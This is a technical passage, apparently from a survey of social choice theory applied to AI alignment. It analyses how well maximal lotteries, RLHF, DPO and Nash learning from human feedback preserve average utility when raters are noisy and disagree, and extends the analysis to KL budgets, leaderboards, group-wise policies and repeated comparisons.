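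Much of the result still holds if we measure loss by the difference instead of the ratio. In the minority–majority population with β = 5 and ε = 0.2, the ratio is 2.34 and the difference is 0.18, almost a fifth of the utility range. We can also calculate the most that a maximal lottery can lose by this measure on any population.

Let d be a rater's utility for the best alternative minus the same rater's utility for the alternative that the lottery draws. The lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with the best alternative, so the mean of σ(βd) − 1/2 is at most zero. We want to know how large the mean of d can be. Because of the shape of σ, a positive d has the least influence per unit of utility when it is 1, and negative values have the most influence when they are small and all the same. The worst case is therefore a minority with d = 1 and a majority with d = −ε, as before. Balancing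 their votes gives a loss of

(s − εh)/(s + h), where s = σ(βε) − 1/2 and h = σ(β) − 1/2.

At the worst value of ε, this is 0.02 for β = 1, 0.07 for β = 2, 0.21 for β = 5 and 0.32 for β = 10. It is about β²/48 for small β and approaches 1/2 as noise disappears. Moving a rater's zero point does not change these numbers.

The main conclusions therefore do not depend on using a ratio. On either measure, the largest possible loss with unlimited data rises as noise falls. Maximal lotteries also remain optimal when each rater makes one comparison and there are many alternatives, because the worst case is again a population in which every pair ties.

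The ratio is still defensible when zero has a clear meaning. If a utility of 0 means that an answer is of no use, a guarantee of 1/2.53 means that raters get at least 39 per cent of the benefit they could have had, even if the best available answer is worth only 0.02 on average. A bound of 0.21 on the difference would guarantee nothing in that case. A small average benefit may also be important if it consists of a large benefit to a few people.

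The ratio is harder to defend when zero is arbitrary, or when zero stands for the status quo and some alternatives make people worse off. Utilities can then be negative, and the linearisation lemma no longer applies. The best average utility could also be very close to zero, and dividing it by the average that a rule delivers would tell us very little.

### When some raters are noisier than others

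The bounds so far are all for raters with the same β. In practice, raters differ in how carefully they read and how much they know, and the guarantee gets worse if these differences are related to their preferences.

Suppose that each rater's β lies between β_min and β_max. We can apply the linearisation lemma to each rater separately, using the steepest tangent and the lowest chord that any rater might have. The rest of the proof for maximal lotteries is unchanged, and it gives a distortion of at most

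(β_max/4)/(σ(β_min) − 1/2).

This bound is tight. In the worst population, a noisy minority has strong preferences, while the reliable majority is nearly indifferent. If β varies between 1 and 5, the distortion is 5.41, compared with 1.08 if every rater had β = 1 and 2.53 if every rater had β = 5.

As noise grows, the distortion approaches β_max/β_min rather than 1 if β_min and β_max fall towards zero at a fixed ratio. Each rater's choice probabilities are then almost linear in utility, with a slope proportional to that rater's β. The win rates therefore reflect a weighted average of utilities in which a rater with twice the β counts twice as much.

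The problem is much smaller if raters' reliability is independent of their preferences. Suppose half the raters have β = 1 and half have β = 5, with the same mix of preferences in both halves. The win rates then follow the average of the two choice curves, which has the same general shape as σ. The distortion is 2.07, the slope of this average curve at zero divided by the slope of its chord.

Most statistical models for raters of unequal quality address a different problem. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a model in which rater u prefers item i to item j with probability σ(γ_u(s_i − s_j)). Each rater has a separate reliability γ_u, but the scores s are the same for everyone. A related method, CrowdBT, gives more weight to reliable raters than to inconsistent ones. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*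 (2025) tested a newer model of this type on several datasets, including judgments of image compression. The model matched the reference ranking best on more than half of the datasets and came second on the others.

Giving reliable raters more weight makes sense when there is one true ranking to find, but it can make the result worse when raters want different things, because reliable raters already have more influence on the win rates. To recover average utility at small β, we would instead have to weight each rater's choices by 1/β. This would require estimating each rater's β separately, and it would increase the sampling error by giving the most weight to the noisiest answers.

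An estimate of β would also be ambiguous, because comparisons alone cannot show whether a consistent rater is careful or cares more about the outcome. For example, a rater with β = 10 and utilities between 0 and 0.5 has the same choice probabilities as one with β = 5 and utilities twice as large, between 0 and 1.

### Other kinds of error

The upper bound for maximal lotteries does not depend on the exact formula for σ. The proof by Gölz and colleagues uses only two properties of the choice curve, namely that it is symmetric around one half and that it is concave for positive differences. For any such curve G, where G(d) is the probability of choosing an alternative that is better by d, the same argument gives a distortion of

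G′(0)/(G(1) − 1/2),

which is the slope at zero divided by the slope of the chord. The minority–majority population shows that this is exact.

The oldest alternative to Bradley–Terry is Thurstone's model, in which the errors follow a normal distribution. If we choose the noise level so that raters prefer the worst possible alternative to the best in 1 per cent of comparisons, the distortion of maximal lotteries is 1.89, compared with 2.34 under Bradley–Terry. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it is 2.47, compared with 3.46. The normal distribution has thinner tails than the logistic distribution used in Bradley–Terry, so the same rate of rare errors implies more noise in close comparisons. The two models' curves look very similar on a graph but give different distortions, so a distortion calculated from a rate of rare errors is only approximate.

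Suppose that raters click at random on a fraction λ of comparisons and otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model. Random clicks shrink every lead by the same proportion, so the slope at zero and the slope of the chord both fall by that proportion and the distortion does not change. The only drawback is that the rule needs about 1/(1 − λ)² times as many comparisons.

Random clicks, however, make the error rate misleading. An error rate of 10 per cent corresponds to a distortion of 1.37 if all the errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, but 2.34 if they come from raters with β = 4.6 who click at random 18 per cent of the time.

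Noise does not limit distortion if raters make mistakes equally often in easy and hard comparisons. Suppose every rater picks the worse alternative 10 per cent of the time, however large the difference in utility. The choice curve then jumps at zero, its slope there is infinite, and the distortion has no finite bound. A majority who slightly prefer one alternative can outvote a minority who strongly prefer the other, just as they can when nobody makes mistakes.

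Raters may instead fail to notice small differences. If they choose at random whenever two alternatives differ by less than 0.05, the curve is flat near zero and no longer concave for positive differences. An alternative worth 0.04 to everyone then ties with one worth nothing, so the distortion ratio is unbounded even though the loss is only 0.04.

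## What the bounds mean for RLHF, DPO and Nash learning

The common methods for training language models on raters' comparisons amount to voting rules. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one reward model to all the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same result without a separate reward model. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a model whose answers no other model's answers beat on average. With unlimited data and no limit on how far training may change the model, RLHF and DPO pick the Borda winner and NLHF produces a maximal lottery, so the bounds for those rules apply. In practice, developers limit the change, which can make RLHF's worst case far worse than Borda's.

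Here, the alternatives are the possible answers to one question. A policy is a probability distribution over those answers, such as the one a language model samples from when it responds.

### One reward model for all raters

RLHF gives each answer x a number r(x), its reward, and chooses the rewards as if a single Bradley–Terry rater had made all the comparisons. This imaginary rater prefers x to y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)). With unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn independently from μ, the best-fitting rewards minimise the logistic loss

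−Σ μ(x)μ(y) · p(x beats y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where the sum runs over all x and y. At the minimum, a small change in any one reward makes no difference to the loss. Differentiating with respect to r(x) and dividing by μ(x) gives

Σ μ(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ μ(y) p(x beats y),

where both sums run over y. The right-hand side is the Borda score of x. The left-hand side is the share of comparisons that x would win if the imaginary rater were real. The fitted model therefore gets the overall share of wins right for every answer, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

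Let f(t) = Σ μ(y) σ(t − r(y)). Every term increases with t, so f does too. By the condition above, the Borda score of x equals f(r(x)). Because f is the same for every answer, an answer with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward.

The cyclic example from the start shows how badly even the best-fitting rewards can match individual pairs. If the three alternatives appear equally often, these rewards are about 0.134 for a, 0 for c and −0.134 for b.

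| Comparison | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 70% | 56.7% |
| b against c | 60% | 46.7% |
| c against a | 60% | 46.7% |

The fitted model predicts the wrong winner in two of the three contests. But a's two win rates add up to 110 per cent in both columns (70 + 40 and 56.7 + 53.3), and the totals for b and c are also the same in both columns.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this identity to Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. In those works, a single Bradley–Terry model had generated the data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the link to Borda for RLHF with raters who disagree, assuming all pairs are equally likely to be compared.

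The proof relies on drawing the two answers independently. Suppose instead that a pair {x, y} comes up with some general probability ν(x, y). The condition becomes

Σ ν(x, y) σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ ν(x, y) p(x beats y).

Each answer's total is still right, but the weights on the left now depend on x as well as y, so no single function f applies to all answers. An answer that wins a larger share of its comparisons than another can receive a lower reward, because it may have been compared with weaker answers. With independent draws, ν(x, y) is proportional to μ(x)μ(y), so dividing by μ(x) leaves the same weights for every answer.

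The proof also assumes that each answer's reward can be set independently, but a real reward model is a neural network that computes all rewards from shared parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. Changing one weight to fit some comparisons then also changes the rewards of other answers. They constructed examples where all raters prefer one answer to another but the fitted rewards reverse the order. Borda never reverses a unanimous preference, so its distortion bound need not hold for such a model.

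Some developers also collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model fitted to such labels follows the Copeland rule instead of Borda. The two rules have the same worst case, but majority labels discard the margins of victory.

### DPO and Nash learning

After fitting the rewards, RLHF trains the policy π to maximise its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, which is the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

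D(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π_ref(x)).

The penalty is zero if the policy has not changed from the reference policy, and it grows as the policy moves probability to answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Under this penalty, the best policy makes π(x) proportional to π_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/λ).

DPO turns this formula around. If the policy has that form, then the reward of x must be λ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)), up to a constant that cancels in every comparison. DPO puts this expression into the logistic loss in place of r(x) and adjusts the policy directly. As Gölz and colleagues show, the loss is then identical to that of the reward model, so its minimum gives the same rewards and the same final policy as RLHF with the same λ. Disagreement among raters makes no difference to the argument. (Papers on DPO usually call λ "β", but it has nothing to do with the reliability of the raters.)

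RLHF and DPO are equivalent only at the exact optimum, and only for a policy flexible enough to represent any distribution. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) stresses that the usual form of RLHF applies the divergence penalty throughout training, whereas DPO limits the divergence only at the optimal solution. A DPO run that stops early can therefore produce a policy that differs from the optimum. The distortion results describe the optimum that both methods are designed to reach.

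As λ falls to zero, the factor e^(r(x)/λ) dominates, and all the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward, which is the Borda winner.

NLHF compares two policies without computing rewards, by drawing an answer from each and measuring how often a random rater prefers the first policy's answer. It then looks for the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent. Without a KL limit, a policy can be any distribution over answers, so this is exactly the two-player game that defines a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) makes this connection and uses it to argue for NLHF.

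Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of the 15 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF favours red. NLHF picks blue, which three of the five people prefer to each of the other colours. They consider RLHF's answer counterintuitive because it overrides a majority.

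However, red may give higher average utility. If each person's utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0 in order of preference, red averages 0.7 and blue 0.6. Respecting majorities is a separate goal from achieving high average utility, and the distortion bounds support NLHF only because it loses less average utility in the worst case.

### A budget for leaving the reference policy

Limiting the divergence keeps a model fluent and stops it from exploiting errors in the reward model. To compare methods fairly, Gölz and colleagues replace the penalty with a fixed budget τ and allow only policies with D(π‖π_ref) ≤ τ. They also redefine distortion to compare a method with the best policy within the budget, so the method is not marked down for missing answers that the budget rules out.

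Their main negative result is that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially in β. The example needs three answers. Almost everyone loves c, but the reference policy hardly ever gives it. The real choice is between a, which nearly all raters like a little, and b, which a tiny minority loves. The minority's share is 10/(10 + e^β), and the majority's utility for a is 1/β. (A shorter sketch of the proof in the same paper gives the minority's share as of order e^β, a misprint for e^(−β).) With β = 10, the population is:

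| Raters | Share | u(a) | u(b) | u(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 0.045% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 99.955% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | | 0.100 | 0.00045 | 0.9995 |

The average utility of a is 220 times that of b, and a beats b in 73 per cent of direct comparisons. But c appears in the data about e^β times as often as either of them (about 22,000 times at β = 10), so the rewards of a and b depend almost entirely on how they do against c.

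Both a and b nearly always lose to c. Out of a million comparisons with c, a wins about 350 and b wins about 499. Majority raters like a more than b, but they prefer c so strongly that a's extra 0.1 of utility raises its wins against c only from 45 in a million to 123. Minority raters are indifferent between a and c, so they choose a half the time, but they always choose b over c. Only one rater in 2,200 is in the minority, but their extra votes for b outweigh the majority's extra votes for a, so b gets a higher reward than a.

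Without a budget this mistake would be harmless, because c has the highest reward and is also the best answer. Suppose the reference policy gives c a tiny probability ε and divides the rest equally between a and b. The budget is τ = log 2, or about 0.69, which is almost exactly the amount needed to move all the probability from an even split to a single answer. The policy can therefore put almost all its probability on either a or b, but it cannot give c much if ε is small enough. RLHF puts almost all of it on b, while the best policy within the budget puts almost all of it on a. The best policy's average utility is e^β/(10β) times that of RLHF, which is a factor of 3.0 at β = 5, 220 at β = 10 and about 22,000 at β = 15.

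The example depends on how small ε is. The following table gives the outcome for β = 10 and τ = log 2 when practically every comparison involves c:

| Probability of c under the reference policy | Average utility with RLHF | Best within the budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.101 | 0.128 | 1.3 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.023 | 0.100 | 4.4 |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.0035 | 0.100 | 29 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.00046 | 0.100 | 217 |

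If the reference policy gives c once in a million answers, RLHF uses most of its budget to make c more likely, which is also the most useful thing to do, so it loses little. The loss becomes large only when c is practically impossible under the reference policy. Language models give probabilities this small to particular long texts, but c stands for every answer that the raters would like as much, in any wording, so the combined probability of all these answers would have to be this small. That is most plausible when the comparisons come from a different source, such as a much stronger model whose answers the model in training cannot produce.

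### How bad the mismatch can get

We can calculate the worst case exactly if the reference policy gives some answers zero probability and the budget allows any choice among the rest. RLHF then picks the allowed answer w with the highest Borda score. Let x* be the best allowed answer. We compare w and x* with an imaginary answer that is worthless to everyone.

As in the proof of Borda's doubled bound, raising an answer's utility from 0 to u(w) raises a rater's chance of choosing it over any given opponent by at most βu(w)/4. The slope of σ is also never less than σ′(β), its value at the largest possible difference, so raising the utility to u(x*) raises the chance by at least βu(x*)σ′(β). Since w has at least as high a Borda score as x*, averaging over raters and opponents gives A(w)/4 ≥ σ′(β)A(x*). The distortion is therefore at most

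1/(4σ′(β)) = (e^β + 2 + e^(−β))/4.

A variant of the example above comes arbitrarily close to this bound. In this variant, the minority's utility for b is tiny instead of 1, and the majority's utility for a is also tiny. The bound is the steepest slope of the choice curve divided by its flattest slope. D*(β) is much smaller because it divides the steepest slope by the slope of the chord, which averages over the steep and flat parts.

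| β | NLHF | RLHF, all answers allowed | RLHF, some answers ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 37.6 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 5,507 |

Noise still limits RLHF's distortion here. For small β, the distortion is about 1 + β²/4, so it approaches 1 as raters become noisier. The mismatch is a serious problem only when raters are reliable, because their comparisons with a far better answer give almost no information about which of two weaker answers they prefer.

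This calculation does not cover every KL budget. When a budget forces the policy to spread its probability, the result depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. Gölz and colleagues name this dependence as the main technical obstacle to a general upper bound for RLHF.

### Why Nash learning keeps its guarantee

With a budget, NLHF plays the same game as before, but both players must choose policies within the budget. The proof for maximal lotteries carries over almost unchanged, except that it now compares the NLHF policy with π*, the allowed policy with the highest average utility. It gives

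A(π*) ≤ D*(β) · A(π_NLHF).

The only new requirement is that the game still has an equilibrium. It does if the set of allowed policies contains its boundary and every mixture of its members, as the set allowed by a KL budget does. Gölz and colleagues note that the bound therefore also holds for other measures of distance from the reference policy.

In the three-answer example, policies within the budget can produce almost nothing but a or b, so the game depends on the direct comparison between a and b. Since a wins 73 per cent of the time, NLHF chooses a. Alipour and Goyal likewise say that maximal lotteries compare the allowed policies with one another, whereas Borda compares them mainly with answers that the reference policy hardly ever gives.

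But the data must include that direct comparison, and if c appears 22,000 times as often as a or b, the pair {a, b} comes up about once in 240 million draws. The guarantee for NLHF assumes that every win rate is known, and no method can learn the one between a and b from any realistic number of comparisons. In practice, a neural network would estimate it from comparisons of similar answers, and the theorem does not bound the error of that estimate. When the data are this lopsided, collecting comparisons between answers that the model can give is likely to help more than changing the method.

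The guarantee also applies to real training, which uses a penalty rather than a budget. In the penalised game, each player loses λ times the divergence of their own policy. If π is the equilibrium policy, no player can gain by switching from π to another policy. A policy with no more divergence than π has no larger a penalty, so it cannot beat π on win rate, or switching to it would be a gain. The policy π is therefore also an equilibrium of the game with the budget τ = D(π‖π_ref), and the bound applies to it.

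The guarantee for the penalised method compares π only with policies that are no further from the reference policy than π itself. With a very large λ, π hardly moves from the reference policy, so the guarantee is almost uninformative. To avoid this problem, Gölz and colleagues fix the budget in advance when they define distortion. If they instead compared each method with policies no further from the reference than its own output, a method that never changed the model would have a perfect distortion of 1.

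### When the pairs are not independent

RLHF has another weakness, unrelated to the reference policy. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, its distortion has no bound for any β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a chain of answers in which each one beats the previous one by majority but has a lower average utility.

The population has three equal groups, and everyone gives the first answer a utility of 1/3. To make the next answer, take the group that likes the current answer most, reduce its utility to zero, and raise the utility of the other two groups by slightly less than half of that amount. Two groups then slightly prefer the new answer and one group strongly prefers the old one. Because the choice curve flattens for large differences, the two mild preferences outweigh the strong one. With β = 5, the chain begins like this:

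| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Wins against the previous answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| 3 | 0.214 | 0 | 0.702 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| 4 | 0.505 | 0.291 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

The average utility keeps falling towards zero. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the fitted rewards can match these win rates almost perfectly by rising at every step. RLHF then gives the highest reward to the last answer, which is the worst.

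The gap in quality between the first and last answers grows slowly. At β = 5, it takes 17 answers for the ratio to exceed 2.53, the bound NLHF guarantees, and more than 200 for it to reach 10. A few comparisons between distant answers would reveal the problem, since the first answer beats the sixteenth 72 per cent of the time. If these comparisons are rare enough, they barely affect RLHF, because they contribute almost nothing to its training loss. NLHF weights each pair equally however often it appears, so its bound still holds if there are enough data on every pair.

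A development team can produce a chain of this kind unintentionally. If the team compares each new version of a model only with the previous one, every release can win its comparison while the average user becomes less satisfied.

### Leaderboards

The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena uses the same statistics to rank language models. As Gölz and colleagues described it in May 2025, it fits a single Bradley–Terry model to all the votes users cast on their own prompts, and ranks the language models by their fitted scores. Here the alternatives are whole language models, a "rater" is a random user with a random prompt, and a model's average utility is how useful it is for a typical request.

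Users bring very different tasks, so they disagree a lot even if each user is consistent. If the pairs are drawn independently, the top model on the leaderboard is the Borda winner. At β = 5, another model on the list could then be up to 3.48 times as useful on average. The top model may be good at beating the leaderboard's mix of opponents, and a company that enters many similar versions of one model changes that mix for every model.

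Chatbot Arena oversampled new and highly ranked models and adjusted this oversampling as votes came in, so its pairs were not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues find this concerning because no bound holds for correlated pairs in general. The actual rankings were not necessarily badly wrong, because the unbounded loss requires a long chain of the kind described above with hardly any other comparisons, and a leaderboard normally compares each model with many others.

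Gölz and colleagues ask whether maximal lotteries or Copeland would give more reliable results. These methods are much easier to try on a leaderboard than in a language model, since a hundred models make only 4,950 pairs and the operator decides which pairs to show. However, a maximal lottery does not rank the models. It might assign positive probabilities to three models and zero to all the others, which is hard to present as a league table. Publishing the table of win rates alongside the scores would let readers see cycles that the scores don't show.

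### Choosing a method

The bounds favour NLHF in every setting, but they describe worst cases, and NLHF would not avoid all of RLHF's failures. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot with RLHF to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which helps the majority a little and hurts the poorer students a lot. If the choice is only whether to mention the grant, NLHF makes the same mistake, because both methods follow the majority when there are two answers.

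Disagreement can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank answers by average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each answer, and a mild technical condition holds. Opinions may vary widely, as long as no answer divides people more than another and liking one answer does not predict liking another. The bad examples all break this requirement because they contain blocs of raters who share a strong preference. Questions about politics or religion are more likely to produce such blocs than requests to fix a computer program.

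How a developer collects the pairs probably matters more for RLHF than anything else. The example in which RLHF's loss is exponential requires comparisons with answers that the reference policy almost never gives. It is impossible if the developer draws both answers from the reference policy, so that μ equals π_ref, but it can still occur if the developer trains on a ready-made set of comparisons between other models' answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion is when μ equals π_ref, and the only lower bound they know for that case is the one for Borda, about β. Alipour and Goyal expect Borda to do better without a strong mismatch between μ and π_ref, but they do not prove it.

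Even a good match may not last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a language model's outputs, unlike the candidates in an election, form a vast, structured space, and that the model changes as its developers collect more data. Comparisons from an early version may provide little information about the answers that a later version gives.

Reweighting can correct some of the mismatch. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the logistic loss that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies in the data, so that the number of paraphrases no longer affects the rewards much. The same first-order condition implies that weighting each answer in a pair by π_ref(x)/μ(x) would make the rewards follow the Borda score against opponents drawn from the reference policy. Reweighting also increases sampling error, because the rarest answers get the largest weights.

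NLHF has drawbacks of its own. Maximal lotteries are easy to compute over a short list, but a language model might give too many different answers to list. NLHF is therefore usually trained by self-play, in which the model's answers are compared with those from its earlier versions. Each round needs fresh answers and a judgment of which is better, whereas DPO can learn from a fixed dataset of comparisons. The judgments in self-play normally come from another model that predicts raters' choices, and its errors affect NLHF just as reward model errors affect RLHF.

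Training also has to converge. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) aims for an approximate equilibrium and measures how far a policy is from an exact equilibrium. An approximate equilibrium, like an approximate maximal lottery, keeps nearly the whole distortion guarantee.

When no answer wins a majority against every other, NLHF has to randomise. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this happens even without a KL penalty. Maura-Rivero and colleagues see randomising as an advantage because a mixture of answers reflects the disagreement among raters. Language models already choose their words partly at random, so users are used to some variation, but two people who ask the same medical or legal question could get conflicting advice. The guarantee also covers only the average over many draws, not the answer one person receives.

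The mixture does not represent groups in proportion to their size either. If one answer beats every other with 51 per cent of the votes, a maximal lottery gives it all the probability and gives none to the answers the other 49 per cent of raters prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes population-proportional alignment as an alternative to both methods. NLHF also handles paraphrases less well than the theory for exact copies implies. Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy of an answer can change a maximal lottery however close the copy is, because even a tiny majority for one wording over another can alter the equilibrium.

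When raters are noisy, distortion alone is a weak reason to accept these drawbacks of NLHF, since RLHF's worst-case distortion at β = 1 is only 1.27 even with some answers ruled out. At β = 5 it is 37.6, so NLHF is much more useful, especially if the comparisons come from other models and include enough pairs of answers that the trained model can give.

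## More information about raters, and losses measured in experiments

The limit D*(β) applies when a rule sees one anonymous comparison from each rater and gives everyone the same lottery. But a company that runs a chatbot may know something about its users, and it can often ask the same person several questions and give different users different answers.

### Different lotteries for different groups

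Suppose half the raters give x a utility of 1 and y a utility of 0, and the other half do the opposite. Any single lottery has an average utility of 0.5, but a policy that receives information about which half a rater belongs to can reach 1. Brodkey and colleagues use this kind of information to extend the guarantee for maximal lotteries from the whole population to groups within it. For each group, they compare the policy's average utility with that of the group's best fixed lottery. A policy that treats members of a group differently can beat this benchmark, so its measured distortion may be below 1.

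If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run NLHF separately in each one. But a 50-year-old woman who works from home may belong to three groups, and she can receive only one lottery. Treating every combination of memberships as a separate group could turn N groups into 2^N, with very few raters in each.

The algorithm that Brodkey and colleagues propose, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps one lottery and one weight per group. All the lotteries start at the reference policy and all the weights start equal. The algorithm then handles raters one at a time:

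1. It mixes the lotteries of the rater's groups in proportion to their weights (multiplied by their learning rates). This mixture is the current policy for that rater.
2. It draws one alternative from the mixture and another uniformly from the rest, and the rater picks one of them. Brodkey and colleagues call this active sampling. In the passive version, all pairs are equally likely.
3. It scores the two alternatives. If the mixture gives the winner probability π(a) and the loser π(b), the winner scores π(b)/(π(a) + π(b)) and the loser scores −π(a)/(π(a) + π(b)). An alternative with probability 0.6 that beats one with probability 0.2 scores 0.25, but if the less likely one wins, it scores 0.75.
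4. For each of the rater's groups, it raises the weight if the group's lottery has a positive average score and lowers it if the score is negative. It also shifts the lottery's probability from the loser towards the winner, then moves the lottery back inside the KL budget if necessary.

The final policy averages the policies from all rounds. The algorithm does not need β, the utilities or the group sizes as inputs.

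The mixture's average score is always zero (in the example, 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.2 × 0.75), so any weight that some groups gain in step 4 comes from others, and the total stays almost constant. If a group's lottery kept beating the mixture among the group's members, the group's weight would eventually exceed the total, so the lottery's advantage must stay small. The probability shifts in step 4 also prevent any fixed lottery from beating the group's lottery by much. So no fixed lottery beats the final policy by much in any group, and by the linearisation lemma, this implies a guarantee about average utility.

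With n raters and a group that makes up a share g of the population, the expected margin by which any allowed lottery beats the policy in that group is at most

ε = 8√(RH/(ng)) + 8RH/(ng).

This holds for all groups at once with probability at least 1 − δ. R is m − 1 with active sampling and m(m − 1)/2 with passive sampling. H is the sum of the KL budget τ, log(2N/δ) and max(1, log(N(1 + ½ log(n + 1)))), and the last term grows extremely slowly with n. The average utility in each group is then at least 1/D*(β) times the best possible, minus 2ε/β. With unlimited data, every group therefore has a distortion of at most D*(β).

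The required number of raters is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population but rises only logarithmically with the number of groups. With six alternatives, six groups, τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1.6 million raters with active sampling and 4.9 million with passive sampling to guarantee ε = 0.1 in a group that makes up a fifth of the population. Having 600 groups instead of six roughly doubles these numbers.

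A policy can meet a distortion guarantee for every group and still exceed it for the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues consider three equal sets of people who all want the same answer. One group contains the first and second sets, and another contains the second and third. A policy that gives that answer only to the second set has a distortion of 2 in each group but 3 overall. Including the whole population as one of the groups solves this.

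### When knowing the group helps

Using groups does not improve the worst-case guarantee if group membership is unrelated to utility. Each group is then a copy of the whole population, and the policy's average output within it is still a lottery. In the minority–majority population where every pair ties, every comparison is also a fair coin flip within each group. Brodkey and colleagues use this to prove that D*(β) remains the best possible guarantee.

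Groups are much more useful if their members want similar things. Define a rater's shortfall as the utility of their favourite alternative minus the utility they receive. Shortfalls lie between 0 and 1, so Brodkey and colleagues can apply the linearisation lemma to them instead of to utilities. With unlimited data, this gives

average shortfall under GLHF ≤ D*(β) × average shortfall under the group's best fixed lottery.

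If all members share a favourite and the KL budget allows the policy to always give it, the right-hand side is zero and the group loses nothing. Approximate agreement also helps. If β = 5, members' favourites are worth 0.85 on average, and the best fixed lottery achieves 0.80, then the shortfall under GLHF is at most 2.53 × 0.05 = 0.127. The average utility is therefore at least 0.723, and the distortion is at most 1.11.

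This bound depends only on differences in utility, so it does not change if we move a rater's zero point. It also holds for an ordinary maximal lottery, with the whole population as the only group.

### Several answers from one rater

Asking raters the same question twice can separate noise from disagreement. In the earlier example, x wins 60 per cent of comparisons at β = 5 either because all raters slightly prefer x or because 68 per cent prefer x while 32 per cent strongly prefer y. If raters' errors are independent, they give the same answer both times in 52 per cent of cases under the first explanation and 85 per cent under the second. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that the covariance of a rater's repeated answers identifies lasting disagreement, and that anonymous single answers cannot identify it.

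But two answers from each rater may not reveal which alternative is best, as the mirror image of the minority–majority population showed. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many answers are needed to rank alternatives correctly by average utility.

If a rater picks x over y with probability p, then β times the difference in utility is log(p/(1 − p)). We can estimate this as log(wins/losses), but the estimate is infinite when the rater picks the same alternative every time. Capping it at the largest possible difference makes strong preferences look weaker than they are. Aiyer and Shao show that, with a cap, ranking two alternatives whose average utilities differ by Δ can take on the order of 1/Δ² comparisons per rater.

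They avoid this with the estimate H(wins) − H(losses), where H(j) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j and H(0) = 0. With k comparisons, its expected value is

Σ (p^j − (1 − p)^j)/j, summed from j = 1 to k.

These are the first k terms of an infinite series for log(p/(1 − p)), and the missing terms shrink exponentially as k grows. On the order of log(1/Δ) comparisons per rater are therefore enough, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can work with asymptotically fewer.

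We can also calculate what the extra answers do to distortion. Suppose we compute a maximal lottery from the averages of these estimates instead of from win-rate margins. Divided by β, the expected estimate follows a curve that has a slope of 1 − 2^(−k) at zero and flattens for larger differences in utility. By the same argument as for other choice curves, the distortion is this slope divided by the height of the curve at a difference of 1:

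| Comparisons of the same pair by each rater | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1.31 | 2.53 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 1.44 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

A second comparison does not help. Reliable raters must make many more comparisons than noisy ones, because a rater who almost never makes mistakes reveals little about the strength of a preference. This rule can select an alternative that loses every majority contest, so the lower bound for ordinary rules with several comparisons per rater does not apply to it.

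Few people would answer the same question ten times. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each. They also propose a randomised method that varies the number of comparisons per rater and needs only a constant number on average, although a few raters must still answer many times.

Memory is a more serious problem, because a rater who remembers their first answer and gives it all ten times gets an estimate of H(10) = 2.93, however weak the preference. If every rater did this, the estimates would contain no more information than a single comparison from each.

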